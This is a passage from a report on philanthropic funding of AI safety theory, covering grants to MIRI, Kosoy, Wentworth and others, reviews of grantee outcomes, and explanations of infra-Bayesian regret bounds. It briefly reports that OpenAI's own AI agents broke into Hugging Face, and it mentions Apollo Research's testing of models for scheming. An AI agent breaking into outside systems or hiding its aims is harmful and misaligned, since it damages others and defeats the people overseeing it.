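Open Philanthropy had warned that it was unlikely to keep supporting MIRI beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But about a year later, it recommended another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

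The main new evidence was one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and improving them over time. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic. Logical induction had been one of the five results in the 2016 review, but the outside reviewers never saw it because MIRI hadn't written it up yet and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

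The technical advisers' opinions, taken together, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it now saw a better case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other safety work. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, since it had made other grants in the field by then. This is hits-based giving. It resembles LTFF's decision to fund Kosoy on other researchers' recommendations, though Open Philanthropy was also overriding other experts' doubts.

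Larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million over two years; a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The same page lists another $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants total $14.6 million, more than 40 per cent of what LTFF gave to all causes in its lifetime. They were for general support, and MIRI also employed research engineers and worked on machine learning, so only part of the money paid for theory. Even so, it is hard to argue that the largest funder neglected theory in those years, though its money went to an institute and LTFF's went to people working alone.

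Open Philanthropy's later priorities favoured experiments more. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, withdrew from several smaller areas. Lightcone Infrastructure, which receives SFF's money on behalf of Wentworth and Lorell, lost the foundation's support. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, with about $40 million available across 21 areas. Most involved experiments on models, but the list included theoretical work on what neural networks tend to learn.

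In 2026 Coefficient Giving still appears to prefer research whose results outsiders can recognise. Stan describes Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how its own AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. A group working on the mathematics of agency usually can't offer such immediate practical help.

Moskovitz's money has also reached theorists through SFF. His 2026 awards to Dovetail and the Eisenstat programme were about 5 per cent of what he gave in the Main Round, but equalled three quarters of SFF's narrow theory total for 2025. These awards don't show that Coefficient Giving's staff have changed their minds, because SFF's recommenders evaluated the applications.

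Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Even if theory's share of AI safety funding stays near 5 per cent, theorists could receive much more than they do now. But Berger's figure covers all of American philanthropy and isn't an estimate of funding for AI safety.

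### Who paid for the main theory programmes

The next table brings together grants to several theory programmes. It draws on the funders' own announcements, so it may leave out other donors.

| Programme | LTFF and SFF | Other funding |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | SFF: $54,000 (2024), $1.6 million (2025, mostly matching) | Open Philanthropy: $14.6 million (2016–2020) |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy, later CORAL) | LTFF: $100,000 (2020), $100,000 (2023); SFF: $140,000 (2025) | MIRI: half of Kosoy's stipend for two years |
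| Natural abstraction (Wentworth and Lorell) | LTFF: $35,000 (2021), $180,000 (2022); SFF: $488,000 (2025) | A private funder: $50,000 (2021) |
| Eisenstat Research Program | SFF: $103,000 (2024), $593,000 (2025) | Moskovitz, through SFF: $435,000 (2026) |
| Optimisation and agency (Alex Altair, later Dovetail) | LTFF: $8,000 (2023) | Moskovitz, through SFF: $1 million (2026) |
| Singular learning theory (Timaeus and others) | LTFF: $8,000 (2023); SFF: $343,000 (2024), $276,000 (2025) | |
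| Power-seeking and shard theory (Turner) | LTFF: about $427,000 in five grants (2020–2023) | |

LTFF's managers referred Wentworth's $50,000 grant to the private funder because he wanted to do general research, and they thought some of it might fall outside what a charity could support. They said that EA Funds would make similar grants itself in future. LTFF's own total therefore leaves out some of the money it helped theorists get.

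LTFF also supported people around these programmes. In 2021 it paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, although Oliver Habryka knew little about him. It later gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, part of Kosoy's agenda, and Liam Carroll $8,000 to explain singular learning theory to computer scientists. These grants were small and could help a programme gain a second or third person who understood it.

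The order of funding varied by programme. Altair received $8,000 from LTFF three years before Dovetail's $1 million award, and Wentworth received small grants for several years before SFF's larger ones. These cases fit the idea that small funders support people before larger donors are ready to. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI does not fit it, because that support began in 2016, before either LTFF or SFF existed.

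### How independent the small funders were

The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) record of supporting theorists is partly Open Philanthropy's, because Open Philanthropy helped fund LTFF. In spring 2021, LTFF applied to SFF for $1–1.5 million because it expected to spend far more than in the previous year. Asya Bergal and colleagues report that it received $1,417,000 through SFF and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy at the end of 2021. This $4 million was nearly twice what LTFF had distributed in the second half of the year. Bergal guessed that the fund would mainly rely on larger funders from then on.

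In 2022 Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of LTFF's money. If every grant drew on the fund's donors in the same proportions, Open Philanthropy paid for about $265,000 of the $588,000 in theory grants LTFF made that year. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while she chaired LTFF. She wrote that her views in the payout reports were her own, and that a grant from LTFF didn't make one from her employer more or less likely.

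Kosoy's second grant shows how hard it can be to separate the funders. LTFF and MIRI shared the cost, and Open Philanthropy had been a major donor to both. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may therefore have helped to pay Kosoy, even though its 2016 reviewers had disagreed about her work. LTFF still made the decision, and its managers were independent enough to fund a theorist whom Open Philanthropy might have turned down.

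In 2023, LTFF tried to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy. For six months, Open Philanthropy agreed to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to a total of $3.5 million. This made LTFF's income depend more on small donors, but Open Philanthropy still provided two thirds of the money raised through the match.

The fund's grantmaking then fell. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants worth $5.36 million over eleven months, or about $490,000 a month, down from $760,000 a month over the previous sixteen months. The version on EA Funds' website also gives an acceptance rate of 19.3 per cent (159 of 825 applications), about half the earlier rate.

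LTFF kept some ties to large donors. In 2025, Open Philanthropy paid $602,000 to EA Funds, LTFF's parent organisation, for operating expenses, not grants. Tallinn's money also continued to reach some of the same managers, through SFF's 2024 award to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). The ARM Fund's *Grants* page presents past LTFF grants as the work of its own grant-making team.

SFF was more independent of Open Philanthropy because most of its money came from Tallinn, but its recommenders were not always independent of the theorists. In 2025, two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, held senior positions at MIRI, which was the receiving charity for half of the Eisenstat award. The Main Track recommended $251,000 of that award. SFF publishes each track's total but not which recommenders supported a project, so outsiders can't tell whether Bourgon or Soares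 took part in the decision.

In 2026, Moskovitz provided about 46 per cent of SFF's Main Round, almost the same share as Open Philanthropy provided to LTFF in 2022. Theorists who apply to SFF now have a second very rich donor who might support them, but they are also more exposed if he changes his priorities, as he did in 2024.

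## What became of the people who were funded

Few people have checked what grantees did with the money. The most direct attempt, by the researcher Nuño Sempere, covers 23 early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Giving What We Can, which advises donors, examined how the fund worked in 2023, and LTFF's managers have described how a few later grants turned out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements list the grants it recommended but don't report their results.

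### Sempere's review of 23 grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. LTFF's first rounds had gone mostly to established organisations, while these two backed more speculative projects and came with fuller explanations. The April 2019 round was much larger than the November one, with 21 grantees and $875,150 in grants (EA Funds, *April 2019*, 2019). By the time of the review, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

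Sempere ran a brief search for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted only a few people. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved what the fund hoped for in its rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Result | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
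| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $35,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. If the six with unclear outcomes all succeeded, the figure would be 74 per cent. As a share of the money granted, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 per cent, because the unclear grants were the largest on average. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up some cases, he found that grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

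He put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, a little below what his table shows, and found it intuitively disappointing. He added that it might reflect the right amount of risk for a fund that expects most grants to achieve little. A reader could also conclude from the table that LTFF had been too cautious, because a fund seeking rare successes shouldn't see half its grants go to plan.

The categories measure results against expectations, so they can't settle this. Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether the videos had produced any researchers or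 donors.

Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. By Matyuhin's account, the grant kept Kocherga going until 2020, when it became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, although he thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier. A project could get a good rating by surviving, and a grant that achieved a hundred times what anyone had hoped would get the same rating as one that did slightly better than planned.

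Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He shared most of his assessments only with some of the fund's managers, so outsiders can't check the ratings. He feared that a bad public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that he might be wrong about them.

He also had ties to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave him $41,337 in November 2020 for a year of independent research, some of it with Ozzie Gooen. Gooen suggested the review and had been a guest manager at the fund a few months before the review appeared.

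Sempere found that grantees with experience in the work they proposed did significantly better. People who pursued research mostly did well too, and those who did not do well seemed to have had vaguer plans. He suspected, though, that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed.

### Why a small sample misses rare successes

If one grant in 50 is a large success, a random sample of 25 grants has about a 60 per cent chance (0.98^25) of containing none, and a sample of 23 has a 63 per cent chance. A reviewer would need to sample 149 grants to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

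A sample can mislead in either direction. If the large success is worth 500 and every other grant is worth 1, the true average is about 11. A sample of 25 grants averages 21 if it includes the large success and 1 if it doesn't, so the reviewer will think the fund is either nearly twice as good as it is or about one-eleventh as good.

Comparing funders is harder still. Suppose a second funder has large successes twice as often, in one of every 25 grants. If a reviewer samples 25 grants from each funder, the better funder's sample will contain more large successes only about 47 per cent of the time. Otherwise the two will tie or the worse funder will come out ahead. If one in 50 of LTFF's roughly 820 grants were a large success, the full record would include about 16, so a reviewer could learn much more from it than from a sample.

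### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can mostly studied how LTFF made decisions, to determine whether to recommend it to donors. Its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, concludes that LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to spend more. It criticises the fund's slow responses and the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning the fund recorded, and attributes these faults mainly to the rise in applications. Giving What We Can recommended LTFF and assigned it half the budget of its own fund for reducing global risks.

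The other half went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, thought Longview's process had less room for improvement than LTFF's but didn't conclude that its grants were better. Money given to LTFF was more likely to reach projects that nobody else would have funded, while Longview's fund often paid for things that another donor would have covered. He found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund.

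Giving What We Can's summary doesn't name the LTFF grants its researchers examined or report what came of them. In his report on Longview, Townsend compared Longview's forecasts for one older grant with public information and found that the grantee had done as well as predicted or better. For another grant, he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the technical premises. Townsend writes that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, and that there are few agreed measures of success.

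The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can and EA Funds belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. It is good evidence that LTFF had a sensible process and too few staff, but very weak evidence about what the grants achieved.

Both of the recommended funds are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page says the 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to LTFF's successor, because its team and remit are different. A new evaluation will probably come in early 2027, once there are grants to review. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says staff would have preferred to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026. For now, donors have less independent guidance on small funders of AI safety than they had three years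 ago.

### What LTFF's managers reported

The managers' own follow-up is more concrete. In their report on grants made from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues describe the results of several projects. They chose projects that were interesting and varied, so these results don't show how often grants succeeded.

Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, where he worked on the technical side of AI governance. He reported that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He published several papers and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He finished in March instead of June, so he didn't need the full grant. Some managers had doubted his research ideas but didn't think this mattered much in a grant meant to build his skills.

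Joshua Clymer received only $1,500, for computing time on his first technical safety project. He and his co-authors tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The models often didn't, even when they probably had the knowledge to answer correctly. The paper and its test set are public, so the grant is unusually easy to assess.

The managers also gave Logan Smith $40,000 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. Smith contributed to work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published very similar research around the same time. Zhang believed Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers LTFF had funded in this area, and he considered this line of work one of the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety.

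A senior safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, and thought that Anthropic had provided enough evidence for others to build on while the independent researchers had not. Zhang found this plausible but wasn't convinced, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to decide. A fund manager and a senior researcher couldn't agree on the value of an experimental result a year later, and agreeing on the value of theory will be even harder.

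### Seven careers

Everyone described below received a documented LTFF grant, either at the start of their career or later. The list was drawn from people who are now well known, which would make any funder look good, so it is not a fair sample of grantees.

| Grantee | Grant | Purpose | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Ngo | Up to $150,000 (2020) | Doctorate at Cambridge comparing human and artificial intelligence | OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 |
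| Lee Sharkey | $44,668 (2020) | A year on monitoring the internal processes of AI systems | Co-founded Apollo Research |
| Mrinank Sharma | $9,798 (2020) | Living costs during a break from his doctorate to study COVID-19 restrictions | Anthropic, until he resigned in 2026 |
| Alexander Turner | About $427,000 in five grants (2020–2023) | Side effects, power-seeking, shard theory and interpretability | Google DeepMind |
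| Adam Shimi | $60,000 (2021) | A year of independent research on goal-directedness | Conjecture, an AI start-up |
| Marius Hobbhahn | $30,103 (by 2023) | Nine months of safety research alongside his doctorate | Co-founded and led Apollo Research |
| Arthur Conmy | $52,000 (by 2023) | Six months of interpretability research with Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind |

Ngo's grant has the clearest account of what it was meant to change. He had left a research engineering job at DeepMind and missed the deadline for university funding. The grant let him start his doctorate without waiting a year, and Asya Bergal, who wrote the rationale, was excited that he would do philosophy full-time instead of engineering. He joined OpenAI in 2021, at about the time the delayed doctorate would have begun. On the narrowest reading, LTFF paid for one year of philosophy. That year may still have been valuable, and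 it may have helped him get a research job at OpenAI instead of an engineering one. The grant may also have cost far less than $150,000, which was the maximum, because he had agreed to return some of the money if he found other funding.

Hobbhahn's stipend was about $3,300 a month, and he already had a place in a German doctoral programme. The money probably gave him more time for safety research but is unlikely to have created his interest in it. He also took part in MATS, a training programme that LTFF had helped to fund. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning that a system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Apollo now attracts larger funders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it, for its work on detecting scheming by AI agents, among 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million.

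LTFF funded Sharkey, another Apollo co-founder, before his research interests became popular. Bergal wasn't sure his proposed method would work on larger systems, but she backed him because his early work was promising, he had good connections with academics, and safety researchers she consulted liked the direction.

Turner is the best example of patient support. His early grants supplemented a doctorate at Oregon State University on how to keep AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. His last and largest grant paid for work on interpretability and shard theory, an account of how training might give a system many separate motives that matter in different situations. By then he could probably have found a well-paid job, so the grant mainly let him choose his own subject for longer. He had moved far from pure theory before Google DeepMind hired him.

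Shimi's grant turned out roughly as Adam Gleave had expected. Shimi found a position, but no generally accepted definition of goal-directedness has emerged. At Conjecture, he set up a programme for new conceptual researchers, so his later work still helped theory, though less directly than the grant was meant to.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, appears in the ARM Fund's list of past LTFF grants only as Conmy's mentor. Conmy's grant paid for six months of work with Nanda, and Conmy later joined Google DeepMind too. It is reasonable to credit LTFF with helping Conmy get there. Nanda is often cited as a success of independent alignment research, but his own career isn't evidence for the fund without a documented grant.

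Sharma's grant was small, and Bergal admitted that the COVID-19 research probably wouldn't have strong effects on the long-term future. She saw Sharma as a promising safety researcher and wanted to help him build a reputation in machine learning, and she knew of no other funder who could pay him at short notice. Sharma later led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, which suggests that the plan worked. He resigned in February 2026 and said he hoped to study poetry.

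Gleave was sceptical about how much such grants change. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) reported in May 2021 that it had given Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate on AI safety. Elders had five offers, but as a non-British student after Brexit, he was ineligible for most funding. Gleave thought this was unusual, since most talented applicants could get a doctorate funded elsewhere, and a grant usually brought forward a career that would have happened anyway. He thought people already doing a doctorate were even more likely to stay in the field without help. If Gleave was right, several of the careers in the table would have been much the same without LTFF, only later or with less free time.

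### People who left little trace

Researchers who leave a field seldom announce it, and funders have little reason to announce it for them. Sempere didn't name the six grantees whose results he rated as failures or disappointments. In the eleven months to March 2024, 25 grantees, who received $790,000 in total, asked LTFF for anonymity. Another 13, who received $530,000, asked it not to publish a report on their grants. Some had good reasons, such as an anonymous grantee who was looking for security weaknesses in biotechnology. Zhang thought this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year.

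Nobody outside the fund can follow these people, or many of those who published only forum posts. The visible record therefore makes the fund's success rate look higher than it was, although Sempere found that some of the silent grantees did useful work.

LTFF was Miles's first significant funder and gave him another $121,575 in 2023–24. Zhang reports that by then one of his typical videos had between 100,000 and 200,000 viewers, more than almost any other technical outreach on AI safety. But Miles had gone a year without releasing a video before he published a long one that partly explained why. A reviewer who checked during that year could have judged the grant a disappointment. LTFF's managers were happy with him overall, though they thought his other projects had achieved less.

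### Early grants to organisations that grew

When Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she picked out seven recipients as "great" in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*: the prediction-market site Manifold, the podcast AXRP, Miles, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, David Krueger's research group, Vanessa Kosoy and MATS. Kosoy is the only theorist. Most of the others teach, inform or organise people, so a grant can influence many careers.

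MATS, originally called SERI MATS, grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which received $60,000 from LTFF in 2021. LTFF also paid about $300,000 for the program's second round. MATS has since trained hundreds of researchers, and most of its money has come from larger funders. Its alumni helped found Apollo Research, the theory group Timaeus, and Leap Laboratories, an interpretability company that received $195,000 in seed funding from LTFF.

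LTFF also gave Krueger $200,000 for students and computers when he started his group at the University of Cambridge. The managers expected up to $120,000 of that back from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Gleave estimated that a safety-focused group would save its students six months to a year of catching up after graduation. The group also helped Mukobi, because the managers counted his internship there in his favour when he applied. Krueger has since moved to Montreal, so Cambridge didn't become the lasting centre Gleave had hoped for.

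These grants were exceptions. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, replied to Bergal that new organisations with substantial budgets took too long for part-time managers to evaluate. LTFF therefore tended to support individuals and struggled to make large grants to ambitious new groups. If the best results came from organisations, as Bergal's list suggests, the fund was poorly set up to find more of them.

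### Who gets the credit

Apollo Research shows how difficult it is to assign credit among funders. LTFF could claim credit for Apollo through its stipends to Hobbhahn and Sharkey and its funding of MATS. Other donors to MATS could claim credit too, as could everyone who funded Apollo directly.

Suppose a research group worth 100 can exist only if one funder pays the founder a stipend and another pays for the founder's training. Each funder can truthfully say the group wouldn't exist without it, so each claims 100, and together they claim 200. If instead either funder's help would have been enough, neither made a difference on its own, so each must claim zero, even though the group wouldn't exist if both had refused.

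The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both problems. Each party's credit is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the founder and the two funders could join. If all three are necessary, each gets a third of the credit. If either funder would have been enough, the founder gets two-thirds and each funder gets a sixth. Sempere had this method in mind when he noted that Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, which reduced LTFF's share of the credit for his videos.

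Funders rarely know which case applies, though the arithmetic is easy once they do. They would need to know whether Hobbhahn would have co-founded Apollo without nine months of extra money, and he may not know himself. Grantees also have reason to overstate how much a grant helped, since they might need the funder again. The most reliable cases are ones where the alternative was clear at the time, such as Ngo's missed deadline or Sharma's lack of any other quick source of money. Both grants changed when someone did something, or for how long, but neither was obviously the reason for a whole career.

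### Does leaving theory count as success?

Of the theorists above, Turner moved to experimental work at a large AI company, and Shimi joined a start-up. Whether these moves count in LTFF's favour depends on what the fund was paying for. Others kept working on theory, and the next section covers what they produced.

If a funder was paying to bring capable people into AI safety, the grantees who later joined Google DeepMind clearly count as successes. Google DeepMind can give a researcher colleagues, computing power and access to its models, which a stipend doesn't provide. Researchers who have thought hard about what could go wrong may also choose better experiments. A researcher's decision to give up theory after working on it full-time is also some evidence about the theory.

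A theorist's move to a company isn't strong evidence that their research was unpromising. Companies pay far more than LTFF did, and a steady job is attractive to anyone who has lived from one grant to the next. Companies can also afford to train their own staff, so a fund that set out to help people nobody else would support achieves less if those people end up at companies.

The new work might also help make AI more capable. LTFF paid Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research with Turner on steering language models into an academic paper. Zhang and his colleagues worried that better steering would make AI products more profitable and speed up their development. Zhang guessed that funding the paper was the right decision, but said the fund's managers often found such cases hard to judge.

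A job at a company therefore counts as a success for a grant meant to support a person, but a grant meant to produce theory succeeds only if somebody can use the definitions or theorems, wherever the researcher now works. Bergal made clear in her rationale for Sharma's grant that she was funding his career and expected little from the research itself, so the grant is easy to judge. Gleave cited both aims in his rationale for Shimi's grant, which succeeded as a way into the field but failed if the aim was a definition of goal-directedness.

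## What the funded theory programmes produced

Over several years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both funded Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory and John Wentworth's work on how minds form abstractions. Both programmes have produced theorems that outsiders can check, and outsiders have had to correct errors in Wentworth's. So far the theorems apply to idealised learners, not to commercial AI models.

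### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

LTFF made two grants to Kosoy, and SFF later funded her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy treats alignment as a problem about learning. An AI system has to learn about the world, other agents and its user, and she wants to prove that it will learn these things well.

Most proofs about learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption, called realisability, is hard to defend for an AI system in the real world, because the world contains other systems as complicated as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and if Bob adopts a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false.

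Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis describes only part of the world. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what will happen, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives. The agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected value across the set.

For example, an agent might know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40 and 70 per cent. It can bet on heads or tails, either of which pays $10 if correct, or take $5 for certain. A Bayesian has to settle on a single estimate, perhaps 55 per cent, and would then bet on heads, which is worth $5.50 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and compares the worst cases. Betting on heads is then worth $4 and betting on tails $3, so it takes the $5.

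The agent can also learn which range is right. Suppose a second hypothesis is that the chance of heads is between 60 and 90 per cent. If that is true, betting on heads is worth at least $6 a flip, even if the chance changes from one flip to the next, so a good learner should end up averaging about $6 or more. If the chance stays at 65 per cent, both hypotheses are true, and the learner has to match the better of the two guarantees.

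Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of this standard. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies regret in repeated choices of this kind, including a large class of problems in which the best achievable regret grows in proportion to √*T*. Ignoring constants, that is a total shortfall of 1,000 over a million rounds, or an average of 0.001 per round.

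Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to tasks with many steps. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it can only narrow down what people will do to a set of possibilities, and people may react to what it did earlier. The general bounds aren't tight, but they are good enough to show which classes of hypotheses a learner can learn at a reasonable rate. For tasks with a limited number of states and actions, the paper improved the best known growth rate of the shortfall from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, that reduces the shortfall from 10,000 to 1,000.

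The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, where specialists referee the submissions. Their review is a more independent check on the funded work than the references from alignment researchers that LTFF had relied on. The referees can tell whether the mathematics is correct and interesting, but not whether it helps with alignment.

### From a bound to an algorithm

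Appel and Kosoy proved that a good learner exists but left open whether a computer could run it in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a special case where a computer can. In this case, the learner chooses a setting and observes an outcome, each a point inside a ball of any dimension. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the setting to the average outcome. An adversary can choose any outcomes that satisfy the true equations on average.

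Their first algorithm keeps a record, in the form of an ellipsoid, of the combinations of setting and outcome it has seen so far:

1. It finds the setting with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes that fit the record, and uses that setting for a block of *n* rounds.
2. It averages the outcomes of the block.
3. If the average fits the record, the learner earned about what it expected, and the block cost it little.
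4. If the average doesn't fit, the learner may have lost a lot, but it enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new information.

The ellipsoid grows by a constant factor each time, so the number of high-regret blocks grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Longer blocks increase the regret from each surprise, but shorter blocks give noisier averages. Blocks of about *T*^(2/3) rounds balance these effects best and give regret of about *T*^(2/3).

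The second algorithm checks the running average after every round and moves on as soon as the average is surprising enough, rather than waiting for the block to end. This reduces regret to about √*T*, which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors.

The authors credit this improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found it after they gave it months of notes. They had proved the first bound and most of the negative results largely by themselves. They also used AI models to draft the proofs in the appendix, over many rounds of revision. The paper came out this month, so outside experts have had little time to check it. If AI models can reliably make improvements like this one, theorists will prove more theorems on the same stipend, and choosing the right definitions will become a larger part of their work.

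The negative results may matter more. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm solves every instance quickly. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the ways of dividing probability among a fixed list of outcomes. This is a very natural case, yet even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently work out the best action in it. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

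Theorists can look for other special cases or settle for methods that usually work. But a developer can't expect to run the general theory just by using a larger computer.

LTFF funded Kosoy as an independent researcher. She now lists affiliations with CORAL and the mathematics faculty of the Technion, an Israeli university. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving funded the 2026 work. This larger funding came several years after LTFF's support, the sequence that advocates of small grants hope for.

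### A test of infra-Bayesian agents

Others have begun to turn the theory into software. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian agent. The team consisted of a mentor and fourteen participants in SPAR, a mentoring programme. A workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference accepted the paper.

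In the most informative experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two options. One had a 70 per cent chance of paying 1 point and the other a 30 per cent chance. In "risky" worlds, the option that paid more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst case. The Bayesian agents in the table started with a probability of being in a risky world and chose the option with the highest expected value.

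| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with correct expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such choices.

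In another test, one option had a 30–70 per cent chance of paying out and the other a 40–80 per cent chance, and an unknown mechanism could change the chances at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guaranteed at least a 40 per cent chance of a payout. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that considered every combination equally likely would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment therefore supports a rather weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

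The team also tested the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box. With $10 possible in the closed box and $1 in the open one, taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent switched to taking only the closed box at exactly that point, though it had nothing to learn because it had been told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

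These are toy problems with a handful of outcomes. The agents' regret in the paper still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the software doesn't achieve the theorems' √*T* rate.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent so cautious that nobody would want to use it, as it did in the mostly safe worlds. A designer could fix this by telling the agent how likely risky worlds are, but the agent would then depend on somebody's estimate, which infra-Bayesianism was supposed to avoid. The defence is that the designer can choose where to use probabilities and where to use worst cases. Aryal's agent used ordinary probabilities to judge which option gave the higher reward, and worst-case reasoning only to judge whether the world was dangerous.

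The standard of success is also low in one respect. In the coin example, suppose the second hypothesis is true and the coin comes up heads 90 per cent of the time. Always betting on heads would earn $9 a flip, yet an agent averaging $6 would have no regret. Appel and Kosoy have good reason to accept this lower standard, because in some problems with many steps, any learner that has to compete with the best action in hindsight will suffer regret that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

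The largest gap is that the learner in both of these papers knows from the start how much reward each outcome is worth. Much of the difficulty in alignment is that nobody can write down what people want in that form. Kosoy and Pathak call their result only a small step towards the learners that alignment would need, which seems right. Results about learning a user's goals under the same weak assumptions would be much closer to the grants' original purpose.

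### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, thank both LTFF and SFF for paying for the work.

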